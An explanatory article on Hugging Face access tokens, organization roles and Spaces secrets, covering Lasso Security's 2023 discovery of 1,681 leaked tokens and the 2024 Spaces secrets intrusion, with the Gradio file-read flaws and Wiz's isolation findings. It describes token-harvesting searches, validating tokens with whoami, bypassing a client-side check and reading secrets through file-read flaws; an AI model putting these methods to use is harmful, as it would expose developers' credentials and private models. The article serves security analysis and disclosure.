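# Leaked Hugging Face access tokens and the 2024 intrusion into Spaces secrets

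## How Hugging Face repositories, tokens and Spaces secrets work

Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, a website where people and organizations share AI models, datasets and small applications. Programs also use the Hub. For example, a script may download a model every time a server starts, and a training run may upload a new version of a model every night. When a program needs to act for a particular person, it uses an access token, a string beginning with hf_ that stands in for that person's password and works for anyone who has a copy.

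In November 2023, researchers found 1,681 working tokens in public code, some of which could be used to change major developers' models. In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to the passwords, keys and tokens that users had stored for their applications on the site. The harm from a leaked token depends mostly on what it gives access to, which varies enormously between tokens.

By Hugging Face's own figures for 2026, the Hub holds over 2 million public models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. It has grown quickly. In August 2022, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues copied nearly every model on the site, 63,182 in total, for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). The Hub already had about fifty times as many models as its nearest rival.

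### Repositories

Every model, dataset or application has its own repository, a versioned folder with an address of the form owner/name. The owner is a person or an organization. A model's repository typically holds its weights (the numbers that training produced, often many gigabytes), a configuration file, a written description and sometimes code.

Underneath is Git, the version-control system that most programmers already use. Git keeps the folder's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records the state of all the files at one moment and points back to the commit before it. A branch is a movable label on one commit, and the default branch on the Hub is main. When somebody adds a commit to main, the label moves forward and the older commits stay in the history behind it. (The Hub also offers Storage Buckets for large files that change often, and these keep no such history.)

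Downloading a model usually takes one line of Python that gives the repository's address. The library finds the newest commit on the Hub's main branch, fetches the files and loads them. The address stays the same when the files change, so a program can load different weights today than it did last week, even if nobody has changed its code. A programmer can avoid this by naming a specific commit.

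Anyone can read a public repository without a token. To read a private repository, a program must present a token whose owner has permission to read it. Some models are gated, which means that anyone can see the model's page, but each user must request access before downloading the model.

Changing a repository requires a token or a login. Users can commit changes locally and push them with Git, using a token as the password. Scripts can commit changes through Hugging Face's Python library, and logged-in users can edit files in the browser. Anyone with write access can push directly to the main branch, and everyone who later downloads the default version gets the new files. People without write access can only propose changes, which someone with write access accepts or rejects.

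### Types of token

A user creates a token on a settings page, chooses its type and copies the string into a script, a notebook or a build system. The website displays the string only once, and the user cannot change the type later, according to *Create a User Access Token*, a guide from the software vendor StackOne.

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A classic read token gives read access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones and those of any organization the owner belongs to. A classic write token also allows changes to every repository the owner can change. With a fine-grained token, the owner picks the repositories and permitted actions when creating it.

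A fine-grained token can allow more than reading and writing files. StackOne's guide mentions separate boxes for downloading gated models, opening proposals on other people's repositories, reading billing information and reading an organization's settings. The owner can set these permissions for the whole account and then override them for individual repositories.

A fine-grained token can still have broad permissions. In July 2026 Hugging Face added ready-made sets of permissions to the form. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists one named "Full Access" alongside "Read-Only" and "Inference". Someone who learns that a leaked token was fine-grained still has to look up which permissions it had.

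Until 2024, Hugging Face also offered organization tokens, which belonged to an organization rather than to any of its members. Automated jobs could use these tokens without depending on an employee's account, but the tokens did not identify who had used them. Hugging Face removed them after the 2024 intrusion, citing better traceability and auditing in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek. Enterprise customers got a replacement in June 2026, when Hugging Face introduced service accounts, according to its *Changelog*. These accounts belong to the organization and accept only fine-grained tokens.

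Classic tokens have lasted longer than Hugging Face's 2024 announcement suggested. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reported at the time that the company planned to retire them once fine-grained tokens could do everything classic ones did. More than two years later, the token creation form still offers both classic types.

### Organization roles

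An organization on the Hub is a shared account for a company, a university department or any other group. Its administrators give each member a role. The definitions in Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* come down to this:

- **Read:** the member can read all the organization's repositories, private ones included, and view its settings.
- **Contributor:** the member can also create repositories in the organization, and can change the ones they created.
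- **Write:** the member can change, rename or delete any repository the organization owns, and create new ones.
- **Admin:** the member has the same power over repositories and also manages the members and the organization's profile.

Hugging Face has since added a no_access role for organization members who should see none of the organization's repositories by default.

The contributor and write roles are easy to confuse, but they affect how much a leaked token can change. Suppose an organization owns 40 models and one of its members created three of them. As a contributor, that member can change only those three, whereas the write role would let them change all 40. Both roles can download every private model in the organization, so a contributor's leaked token can expose all 40 models even though it can alter only three.

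### What a given token can reach

The Hub applies two limits to every request. One is the token's own permission, and the other is what the token's owner may do in the repository concerned. A request succeeds only if both allow it. In set notation, the reach of a token is the intersection

reach = (what the token permits) ∩ (what its owner may do).

A write token cannot change a repository that its owner can only read, and a read token cannot change anything, even if its owner is an administrator.

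A hypothetical researcher, Mara, keeps a few private models under her own account. She has the write role in organization A and the read role in organization B, and neither organization has set further restrictions. The table shows what each of three tokens she might create can reach. All three can also download ordinary public models, which requires no token.

| Mara's token | Her own repositories | Organization A (write role) | Organization B (read role) |
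|---|---|---|---|
| Classic read | Read all | Read all | Read all |
| Classic write | Read and change all | Read and change all | Read all |
| Fine-grained, with read and write permission for one model in A | No private access | Read and change that model | No private access |

If Mara pastes the classic write token into a public notebook, anyone who finds it can replace the weights of any model in organization A and download every private model in organization B. B is exposed even though nobody there made a mistake, and its administrators may not know the token exists. If she leaked the fine-grained token in the last row instead, only one model would be at risk.

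The token string doesn't show any of this, so a token for a student's empty account can look like one that opens a company's entire catalogue. A classic token's reach can also change after it is created, because it has no list of repositories attached and depends on its owner's rights. If organization B later promotes Mara to the write role, the old token in the notebook can change B's models too. Somebody assessing a leak therefore needs to ask what the owner could do over the whole period of exposure, not only when they made the token.

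As a third condition, administrators of organizations on paid plans can refuse classic tokens altogether or require approval for each fine-grained one. By default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, organizations accept both kinds without approval. If organization A refused classic tokens, Mara's classic write token would stop working there but would still work on her own repositories and B's.

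### The write role and the models it covers

Under the security principle of least privilege, each account has only the rights its work requires. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues at Purdue University and Loyola University Chicago argued that organizations on the Hub break this principle, since a member with the write role can modify any model the organization owns, and an attacker who took over that member's access could insert malicious code.

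Their evidence came from Hugging Face's public documentation, which two of the researchers analyzed, and from some trials in which they created and used models as individuals and as members of organizations. They did not report an actual attack by this route, but their point is that the write role permits one, and it still does under Hugging Face's current definition.

Administrators in some organizations can now put related repositories into a resource group and give members a separate role within that group. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, members must join a group to access its repositories, and a private repository in a group is invisible to members outside it. If organization A put its unreleased models in a group without Mara, her leaked token would no longer reach them, despite her write role in the organization. Combined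 with the no_access role, resource groups come fairly close to what Jiang and colleagues were asking for.

This is only a partial solution. Resource groups require a paid Team or Enterprise plan, so a university lab or volunteer project on a free account has only the contributor role and narrowly scoped tokens. The contributor role works poorly when several people maintain the same model, because contributors can change only repositories they created.

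Paying customers also have to sort their repositories into groups. The write role covers every repository in a group, so a group of 30 models has the original problem on a smaller scale. Administrators can also set a group to add all members of the organization automatically, at whatever role they choose. Choosing write would bring back much the same exposure that Jiang and colleagues described. An administrator can invite an outside collaborator from a single private repository's settings page, but the invitation gives access to that repository's whole group, according to a later entry in Hugging Face's *Changelog*.

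The 2023 criticism therefore still seems to hold for organizations on free accounts. Whether it holds for paying organizations seems to depend on how carefully they have defined their groups. An outsider who finds a leaked token usually cannot tell which case applies.

### Spaces and their secrets

The applications on the Hub are called Spaces. A typical Space is a web page where a visitor types a question or uploads a picture and a model produces an answer. Hugging Face hosts the page and, for most types of Space, runs the program behind it.

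A Space's code sits in a Git repository, and the same roles and tokens control who can change it. When somebody pushes a commit to a Space, the Hub rebuilds the application and restarts it with the new code, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*. New model files, by contrast, have no effect until somebody downloads and loads them.

Many Spaces need credentials. A Space that loads a private model needs a Hub token, while one that sends visitors' questions to another company's model may need that company's key, and one that saves results in a database may need the database password. If a developer writes these credentials into the code of a public Space, every visitor can read them in the repository, and they remain in the Git history even if the developer later deletes them from the code.

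Hugging Face therefore lets the owner store such values separately, as Space secrets. The owner enters a name and a value on the Space's settings page. Once it is saved, nobody can read the value back from that page, and a person who duplicates the Space gets its code without the secrets. The same page has a field for variables, which are public and meant for harmless settings. The Hub copies variables into duplicates, so a developer who enters a key there by mistake makes it public and lets it spread to other Spaces.

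These protections apply when someone views the settings page or copies the Space. They cannot hide the value from the application, which needs the actual password to log in to the database. Most Spaces receive secrets through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. If the owner has stored a secret under the name DB_PASSWORD, the Space's code reads the variable of that name and gets the password as plain text.

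For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot application that ran whatever they typed as a system command. They deployed it privately on Hugging Face and two similar platforms, and stored secrets for the application so they could see where the values went. On Hugging Face, the application received the secrets as environment variables.

All code running in the Space's process, including every software library it loads, can read the process's environment variables. Other programs that the application starts normally receive a copy of them. If a flaw in the application lets visitors run their own commands, they can read the secrets too, and Gu and colleagues list this among the consequences of such flaws. None of this requires breaking into the system where Hugging Face stores the secrets.

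Carelessness can have the same result. Developers often print values while debugging, and whatever a Space prints goes into its log. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face masks its own tokens there, which it recognizes by the prefix hf_, but does not mask other secrets. A database password or another company's key would appear in full.

Static Spaces are web pages with no program running on Hugging Face's side, so no server process can receive a secret. Hugging Face instead makes both variables and secrets available to the JavaScript that runs in the visitor's browser. Anyone who opens a public static Space and knows where to look can therefore read a key stored as a secret.

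## The 2023 search that found 1,681 working tokens

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched public code for Hugging Face tokens that people had published by accident. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reported on December 4 that 1,681 of the tokens they found still worked.

The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* describes Lasso as a startup that specializes in security for language models, so the company had a commercial interest in the subject. Lanyado's post recommends that companies adopt a security product for AI development and ends by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration of Lasso's own. That interest is a reason to be careful with the post's more dramatic language, but not much of a reason to doubt the token count, which Hugging Face did not dispute in its public reply.

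Lasso's researchers wanted to know whether leaked tokens would let an attacker tamper with a model that other people build on, alter training data, or steal a private model. All three dangers come from a list of risks to language models by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security.

### Finding and testing the tokens

Hugging Face tokens are easy to search for because they share a format, which can be described with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text of a certain form. GitHub, where many programmers publish their code, accepts regular expressions in its code search. Lasso's pattern covered users' tokens and the older organization tokens. One search matched about 2,400 pieces of code, but GitHub displayed only the first 100.

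The researchers got past this limit by splitting the search into many narrower ones, each for tokens that began with a particular pair of letters. Each search then returned few enough results to read in full. There are 26 × 26 = 676 letter pairs if case is ignored, so 2,400 matches spread evenly would average fewer than four per search.

The Hub's search did not accept patterns, so the researchers searched for fragments of tokens. Some results only resembled what they had typed, so they had to adjust the method and scan again.

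Lanyado wrote that this process found all of the tokens on both sites, which seems too strong. GitHub currently searches only the default branch of each repository, skips files over 350 KiB, and warns that it has not indexed all code. Its search would miss a token that a developer had deleted from the newest version of a file but not from the Git history. According to Hugging Face's *Search*, the Hub's index covers the written descriptions of models and datasets and the app.py file of each Space, so it would miss a token in a training script uploaded alongside a model. These limits are as of 2026 and may have been different in 2023, but 1,681 is probably best treated as a minimum for the two sites.

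A string that looks like a token may be a made-up example, or its owner may have revoked it. The researchers therefore tested each one with whoami, a request that asks the Hub which account a token belongs to. Developers use it routinely to check which account their program is logged in to. For each live token, the researchers received:

- the owner's username and email address
- the organizations the owner belonged to, and the owner's permissions in each
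- the permissions of the token itself

This was enough for the researchers to list the public and private models and datasets that each token gave access to. Anyone else who found one of these tokens could have done the same within seconds.

An unsigned news article, *Meta AI Models’ Vulnerability Exposed Through API Token Breach*, gives a total of 1,976 tokens, which would mean that 85% still worked. It also reports 1,326 tokens on GitHub and 370 on the Hub. These add up to 1,696, or 15 more than the number of live tokens. Perhaps 15 tokens appeared on both sites, but the article doesn't explain the difference. These additional figures need some caution because the article also wrongly describes Bloom and Pythia as Meta's models.

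### What the live tokens could reach

The table gives Lanyado's main figures. The percentages are shares of the 1,681 live tokens.

| Finding | Number | Share of live tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Live tokens | 1,681 | 100% |
| Users' tokens with write permission | 655 | 39% |
| Those with write permission to an organization | 77 | 4.6% |
| Organizations whose accounts the tokens could reach | 723 | |
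| Widely downloaded datasets that the tokens could change | 14 | |
| Private models that the tokens could download | over 10,000 | |
| Datasets associated with those models | over 2,500 | |

The drop from 1,681 working tokens to the 77 that could change more than their owners' personal repositories is probably the most useful guide to how serious the leak was. About six in ten of the working tokens had no write permission, so they could expose private files but not alter anything. Another 578 had write permission, but apparently only for their owners' personal repositories. Some of those repositories may have been popular, but many personal accounts on the Hub contain little that anyone else uses.

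The figure of 77 is a count of tokens, not organizations. The two counts can differ because one person can belong to several organizations, and several members of one organization can each leak a token. Lanyado did not report how many organizations had repositories that an outsider could have changed.

The figure of 723 organizations is harder to interpret, because it includes every organization that a token could access in any way. A read token could expose all the unreleased models an organization keeps on the Hub, but it gives a stranger almost nothing if the organization publishes all its models openly. The 723 included the BigScience Workshop, an international research collaboration, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, although Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* called them "corporate accounts".

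The private models were the largest loss that Lasso identified. Lanyado wrote that the researchers were able to "steal" (his quotation marks) over ten thousand of them, and the only download he illustrated was of one Microsoft model. The number seems to describe what the tokens made available rather than what Lasso copied. He did not break it down by owner. The models could have been spread over hundreds of organizations or belonged mostly to a few prolific users, which would be a different problem, and many could have been abandoned experiments.

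It is also unclear how many of the 2,500 datasets were private, since Lanyado described them only as associated with the models. He thought datasets deserved more attention. OWASP's list included "Model Theft" but had no entry for stolen data, and he proposed widening the name to cover both.

The 14 datasets were a small fraction of the 250,000 on the Hub at the time, but people were downloading them tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month, and anyone with the tokens could change them. Lanyado did not name the datasets.

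TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* mistakenly described the 655 users' tokens with write permission as "655 organizations' tokens", which would have been a much worse exposure. A later newsletter article, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, may have made the same mistake when it described access to over 600 accounts belonging to organizations. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* quoted the original sentence in full, including the figure of 77.

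The mistake matters because it implies that outsiders could have changed models in nine out of ten of the 723 organizations. Lasso found that 77 tokens allowed changes in an unstated number of those organizations.

### Whether the researchers could have changed Llama 2

Lanyado's most serious claim was that Lasso had gained full read and write access to the organizations behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia. These were three of the best-known families of open models at the time, and he wrote that Lasso could have manipulated models with millions of downloads. According to the unsigned article, this access came from one token with write permission for Llama and two with write permission for Pythia and Bloom.

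The post illustrates the claim with a short experiment. The researchers searched Meta's organization on the Hub, meta-llama, for a model named "test" and found nothing. They then used a leaked token to create an empty repository with that name, searched again, and found it listed among Meta's models.

This proves that the token had write permission and that its owner could create repositories in Meta's organization. That access would have been enough for a stranger to upload a harmful model to an address beginning with meta-llama/, and most people would have taken the model for Meta's own work.

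The experiment does not prove that the token could alter Llama 2. Under Hugging Face's current role definitions, contributors can also create repositories, so a contributor's token would have produced the same result. Overwriting the Llama 2 weights would have required the write or admin role, unless the token's owner had created the Llama 2 repositories.

The researchers also had the whoami reply, which included the token owner's permissions in each organization. That is presumably why they said they could change existing models. If the reply listed the owner's role in meta-llama as write or admin, the claim was almost certainly correct.

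There was also a good reason not to demonstrate an edit to Llama 2. Many people and companies were downloading the model, and even a harmless change would have been unauthorized. The researchers could have asked Meta for permission, but Meta rightly revoked its tokens on the day it heard about them.

An attacker with this token could probably have replaced the Llama 2 weights, though this has not been shown. The claims about Bloom and Pythia are a little weaker, because Lanyado did not describe even a test repository in those organizations. His list of key findings also includes full access to Hugging Face's own repositories, but his fuller discussion of write access omits them.

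Lanyado did not explain whether he counted contributors' tokens among the 77 with write permission to an organization. If he did, some of the 77 could have been used to add new repositories but not to change the existing ones.

His headline also refers to "millions" of vulnerable users, which seems to come from download counts. These can overstate the number of users, because one server that fetches a model every time it restarts can account for hundreds of downloads. A leaked token also would not have harmed anyone who downloaded a model before an attacker changed it.

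### Deprecated organization tokens that still worked

Lasso's second finding involved organization tokens, which Hugging Face was phasing out. The company had announced that they were deprecated and had changed its Python library to refuse them. An older version of Hugging Face's *Login and logout* says that the login function stopped with an error if a user supplied an organization token, because only personal tokens were valid.

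This check was weak because it took place in the Python library, which runs on the user's own computer and whose code anyone can read and edit. It could stop someone from using an old token by mistake, but not a person willing to change a few lines. Only Hugging Face's servers can reliably refuse a token, because an outsider cannot edit the code that runs there.

The researchers changed the login function slightly so that it would accept organization tokens. They could not write to repositories, presumably because the servers had stopped allowing it, but they could still read them. They downloaded one of Microsoft's private models with an organization token they had found in public code.

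A Microsoft employee who tried the same token through the unmodified library would have received an error. They could reasonably have concluded that the token was dead and that removing it from old code was not urgent, while anyone who found it could still use it to copy private models. An error message from a client library therefore does not prove that a leaked token no longer works.

Lanyado reported that Hugging Face fixed the flaw after Lasso described it, and that organization tokens could then no longer be used to read anything. He did not say how many organization tokens the search found or how many private models they gave access to.

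### Notices, revocations and the call for scanning

Lasso emailed the affected users and organizations at the addresses whoami had returned, advising them to revoke their tokens and delete them from their code. Revoking is more urgent because a token deleted from a file remains in the Git history and in any copies others have already made.

According to Lanyado, Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among the owners that revoked their tokens and took down the code on the day they received the report. He did not say how many owners failed to respond, but Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token Lasso had detected.

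Hugging Face and Lasso disagreed about who was responsible. In its statement, Hugging Face said the tokens were exposed because users had posted them on the Hub, GitHub and other sites, and recommended that people not publish tokens on any code hosting platform. Lanyado agreed that developers should stop writing tokens into their code, but wrote that Hugging Face and similar platforms were not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked. He wanted Hugging Face to scan public code constantly and either revoke the tokens it found or warn their owners.

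Lanyado seems to have the better argument. Each leak began with a user's mistake, but with so many users such mistakes are bound to happen, and owners can't respond to leaks they don't know about. Hugging Face can revoke any token without waiting for its owner. GitHub had already set a precedent by revoking several kinds of its own tokens when people pushed them to public repositories.

Hugging Face told TechTarget that it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public repositories, and that it planned to detect malicious behavior and give companies finer control over token permissions. Much of what Lanyado asked for has since arrived:

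- Hugging Face's user tokens appear among the default patterns for GitHub's automatic secret scanning in GitHub's *Secret scanning expands default pattern support* (2025).
- On the Hub itself, Leon, in *TruffleHog Partners With Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets*, announced scanning with TruffleHog, a tool that searches files for passwords, keys and tokens.
- A person who finds somebody else's token can now send it to Hugging Face, which invalidates it at once and emails the owner.

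Had that last service existed in 2023, Lasso could have disabled all 1,681 tokens itself on the day it found them.

These measures have not ended the problem. Tenable (2025), a security company, found a Hugging Face token with privileged permissions in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, an open-source AI project. The token put three organizations on the Hub at risk. The maintainers had not responded to earlier messages, so Tenable advised treating every model from those organizations as untrusted until somebody fixed the problem. Later scans have also covered far more than Lasso's did. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey counted 221,303 live credentials of all kinds in the Hub's public datasets.

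### Whether anyone had used the tokens before

Lasso searched for live tokens and worked out what they could access. It did not look for signs that someone else had already used them, and it reported neither misuse nor evidence that none had occurred. Nothing in Lanyado's report supports Techzine's statement that the researchers "appear to have gotten to the leaks in time".

In the statement TechTarget quoted, Hugging Face discussed the cause of the leak and its plans to prevent others, but not whether it had checked its records for suspicious use of the 1,681 tokens.

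Lanyado did not report how long the tokens had been public, so an attacker might have had a day to find a given token, or a year. Lasso searched with functions that GitHub and the Hub offered to everyone, and a criminal could have thought of splitting up the search just as easily.

The same-day revocations limited only later misuse. Anyone who had already used one of these tokens to change a model would normally have left a commit in the repository's history, where the owner could see it, but downloading a private model would have left no trace there.

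## The 2024 intrusion into Spaces secrets

The tokens Lasso found had leaked because people put them in public code. Hugging Face recommends storing credentials as Space secrets instead. One of its automated accounts, token-scanner, posts this advice on Spaces whose code seems to contain a token, as in *You might be exposing a secret token, is this intended?* On May 31, 2024, about six months after Lasso's search, Hugging Face announced that an intruder might have read some users' Space secrets, which meant that credentials stored as the company recommended were also at risk.

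### What Hugging Face disclosed

Hugging Face published the announcement, "Space secrets security update", on a Friday. Earlier that week, its team had detected unauthorized access to the Spaces platform, "specifically related to Spaces secrets". The company therefore had "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed without authorization", as quoted in TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*.

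By then Hugging Face had revoked "a number of" its own tokens that were among those secrets and had emailed their owners. It called this a first step, according to a passage reproduced by Heimdal Security. The company advised users to replace any key or token and to consider switching to fine-grained tokens. Kovacs's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that it had also called in outside forensic experts and notified law enforcement and data protection authorities.

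The reports to data protection authorities do not prove that the intruder took personal data. European Union law generally requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, so they often report before they know what happened.

Hugging Face confirmed that someone had gained access to the platform but only suspected that the intruder had read secrets. Some coverage missed this distinction. SC Magazine referred to "the secrets leaked", and the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024) presents the exposure of tokens and keys as fact. The difference matters little in practice to anyone who had a secret in a Space at the time. Hugging Face presumably thought theft likely enough to justify revoking tokens, which breaks any application that relies on them.

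| Question | Hugging Face's public answer |
|---|---|
| Did someone gain unauthorized access to the Spaces platform? | Yes |
| Did they read users' secrets? | It suspected so, for a subset |
| How many users or Spaces did this affect? | None |
| How did the intruder get in? | None |
| How long did the intruder have access? | None, beyond detection in the week of May 27 |
| Did anyone use the stolen secrets? | None |

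TechTarget thought the scope could be substantial because Hugging Face had urged all users to act. This is weak evidence, because a company might give everyone the same advice as a precaution if it knew that only a few Spaces were affected, or if it didn't know how many were.

The missing duration is probably the most awkward gap for users. The access could have begun an hour or several months before it was detected, so a user cannot rule out exposure by showing that a secret was in a Space only briefly, or only in the spring.

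Hugging Face said it would continue to investigate, but it does not seem to have published the results. When BTW Media reviewed the public record in July 2026, it still relied mainly on the announcement of May 31, 2024.

### Why Hugging Face could not revoke other companies' keys

Suppose Mara, the hypothetical researcher, had a Space with three secrets: a Hugging Face token, a key for another company's language model, and a database password. If an intruder had copied all three, Hugging Face could have disabled only the token.

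Hugging Face's servers check Hugging Face tokens, so once the company revokes one, every copy stops working, including the thief's. The other company's servers check the language model key, and the database checks its own password, so Hugging Face could not revoke either. It could have deleted both values from the Space's settings, but that would have broken Mara's application without affecting the thief's copies. The thief could still have run up charges on her language model account and read her database until she replaced the key and the password herself.

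This also limits what a user can conclude from not receiving an email. Kovacs wrote that Hugging Face had notified "impacted users", but the company said only that it had emailed users whose tokens it had revoked. A user whose Space held only a database password had no token to revoke, so they might have heard nothing even if the intruder had read the password.

### The Gradio flaws

Outside researchers had already reported two sets of weaknesses that could have exposed Space secrets. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the intruder used either.

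Some of these weaknesses were in Gradio, an open-source Python framework that Hugging Face maintains and many developers use to build the web page for a Space. The security company Horizon3.ai reported two Gradio flaws to Hugging Face in December 2023. Its researcher Naveen Sunkavally described them in a post that Security Boulevard republished as *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face*.

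A Gradio application often sends visitors files, such as a picture that a model has just produced. It keeps these files in a temporary folder and should not serve anything else. Both flaws let a visitor obtain files from elsewhere on the server. The visitor did not have to log in unless the owner had turned on Gradio's own authentication. Linux exposes a running program's environment variables as a file, and a Space's secrets are among those variables, so a visitor who could read any file could also read the secrets.

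| Catalogue number | What went wrong | Affected versions of Gradio | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-51449 | The check that a file was inside the temporary folder mishandled subfolders | 4.0 to 4.10 | 4.11 |
| CVE-2024-1561 | Visitors could call internal functions, including one that copied any file into the temporary folder | 3.47 to 4.12 | 4.13 |

The subfolder flaw was apparently an old mistake that returned when Gradio's developers reorganized the code for version 4.0. The same attack worked on versions before 3.33.

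Horizon3 stored a secret in its own test Space and used the flaws to read it back, showing that they could expose secrets. Hugging Face fixed the subfolder flaw within three days of the report and the other within a week.

However, each Space runs the version of Gradio recorded in a file in its repository, and that version normally stays the same until the owner changes it. Fixing Gradio therefore did not protect Spaces that were already running an older version. Owners still using Gradio 3 had to move to version 4, which had changed a great deal, because the last release of Gradio 3 still had the function-calling flaw.

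After Hugging Face's announcement, Horizon3 restarted its test Space. On June 2, 2024, it confirmed that the Space was still running Gradio 4.10 and that the flaws still exposed its secrets. A "substantial portion" of the other Spaces it checked were also out of date, though Sunkavally gave no figure and did not say how many of them held secrets.

Horizon3 reported this to Hugging Face, which spent the following week adding rules to its web application firewall. The firewall blocks requests resembling known attacks before they reach an application. The new rules covered these two flaws and four similar ones. Horizon3 repeatedly tried to get past the rules and reported what it found. On June 7, Hugging Face emailed the owners of outdated Gradio Spaces and added a warning to the website.

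Sunkavally expected attackers to eventually find ways around the firewall, so he urged owners to update Gradio as well as replace their secrets. Owners needed to update Gradio first. If they followed Hugging Face's May 31 advice and put a new key into an outdated Space, visitors could still read it.

Sunkavally wrote that Horizon3 had "no idea" whether the intruder used these flaws. They were available at the time, needed no special access, and exposed the kind of data that Hugging Face was worried about. An attacker could have automated the process and tried it on thousands of Spaces. Only outdated Spaces would have leaked their secrets, which would fit Hugging Face's reference to "a subset".

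On the other hand, the flaws were still open two days after the announcement. If Hugging Face's investigators had already traced the intrusion to Gradio, they would presumably have blocked the attack before Horizon3 wrote to them. But the investigation was only days old, and they may have made the connection later. Hugging Face also described the intrusion as access to its Spaces platform, whereas an attack through Gradio takes secrets from individual applications. This wording is only slight evidence against Gradio, because companies do not always choose their words carefully.

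Gradio has had more security problems since then. In July 2024, Hugging Face had the security firm Trail of Bits examine it for four weeks. The firm's *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 issues, eight of them rated high. Its *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) reports that these included further ways to leak files in some configurations, and that the developers had dealt with all of the issues in Gradio 5. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a later flaw that could give visitors the server owner's Hugging Face token. It affected some applications hosted outside Spaces, and version 6.6.0 fixed it.

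### Weak isolation between customers

Hugging Face runs code from many customers on shared machines, so it needs barriers to stop one customer's code from reaching another's data. On April 4, 2024, eight weeks before the announcement, the cloud security company Wiz reported that its researchers had bypassed some of these barriers.

The researchers began with the Inference API, which let people try a model on the Hub without installing it. They uploaded a private model in pickle, a Python file format that can run code when opened. When they asked the service to use the model, Hugging Face's machine opened the file and ran their code.

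That code should have had very few rights, but the researchers found that it could contact an internal cloud service that supplies each machine's identity, and could use the reply to act as the machine. This gave them wider rights in the cluster, the group of machines that ran customers' models. They could read secrets there, which they said could have led to other customers' data.

It is not entirely clear how far the researchers went. The original post mostly describes what an attacker could have done with this access, but a shorter entry in Wiz's collection of cloud incidents states that they did reach other customers' models, Spaces and datasets.

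Wiz researchers also created a Space that ran their own commands, but they found the environment for running applications "quite restrictive and isolated". They got further in the earlier build stage, when Hugging Face turns a user's uploaded code into an image, which is a package containing the application and the software it needs. They ran commands during this stage and found a shared store of images belonging to many customers. They could download or overwrite any image in the store.

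Wiz warned that an attacker could have used this to tamper with other customers' Spaces. The attacker could also have read their secrets, because a Space started from an altered image would have exposed its environment variables to the attacker's code.

This route fits Hugging Face's description of access to the platform somewhat better than Gradio does, and it could have reached Spaces running any version of any framework. The timing fits less well, because Hugging Face wrote in a post accompanying Wiz's report that it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. If so, the route was closed well before the company detected the intruder in late May.

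Hugging Face never published when the intrusion began, so the intruder could have got in before the repairs and kept some form of access. They could also have found a similar weakness that Wiz had missed. No public evidence supports either possibility. The repairs themselves call for slight caution because Wiz mentioned that a penetration test to check them was still under way. Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, so neither company was wholly disinterested.

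The intruder may have used neither route. A stolen employee password or an unreported flaw would fit the announcement just as well. The Gradio and Wiz findings are the obvious candidates partly because researchers published them, which does not make them more likely than unpublished routes.

### What the announced measures could and could not do

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it also announced several security changes, which Kovacs quotes at length. These changes could make a future theft harder or less damaging, but they could not recover any secret the intruder had already copied.

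The change most directly related to Spaces secrets was the addition of a key management service, which keeps encryption keys separate from the data they protect. In a typical setup, the platform's database holds only an encrypted version of each secret. When an application starts, the platform uses the service to decrypt the secrets the application needs. The service checks that each request comes from a permitted system and logs it.

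Someone who copied the database or an old backup would then get only unreadable text. The records could also help investigators work out which secrets an intruder had decrypted, which Hugging Face may have struggled to do in 2024. The company does not seem to have published details of its own setup or of how it stored secrets before, so outsiders cannot tell how much security improved.

Encryption in storage does not protect a secret after the platform has decrypted it and passed it to a running Space. In tests that Gu and colleagues published in 2026, applications on Hugging Face still received their secrets as ordinary environment variables. A key management service would therefore not have stopped an attack through the Gradio flaws, and it would give limited protection against an intruder who took over a part of the platform allowed to request decryption.

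Hugging Face also removed organization tokens completely. It had already blocked the use that Lasso reported, so the main benefits were better traceability and protection against any remaining way to use a forgotten token.

After the removal, teams that used organization tokens in automated jobs had to replace them. For most, the simplest replacement was a team member's token. If that member chose a classic token, a leak could do more harm than before because it might also affect other organizations.

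In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) began letting some of these jobs publish models from build systems such as GitHub's without a stored token. Each time a job runs, the build system proves its identity to the Hub and receives a short-lived token, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains. A thief who copied the job's settings would not find a lasting Hugging Face token there.

Hugging Face also announced better detection of leaked tokens, which it would then invalidate. This works well for tokens in public code. Hugging Face has since extended detection to some private code. In July 2025, Ahmad, a user of Hugging Face's forum, reported getting an error because the files in a private Space contained a valid token.

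Better scanning would have done much less about the tokens in this intrusion. A thief who copies a token from a Space's secrets has no reason to post it anywhere, so a scanner has nothing to find. Hugging Face could revoke those tokens only because it suspected which secrets the intruder had read. Better scanning also does not let Hugging Face cancel keys issued by other companies.

Hugging Face planned to retire classic tokens, which would have reduced the damage from a stolen Space secret more than the chance of theft. A Space that downloads one private model needs access only to that model, but a classic token would give a thief access to far more. The benefit would have depended on users choosing narrow permissions for their new tokens. Hugging Face still offered classic tokens in 2026.

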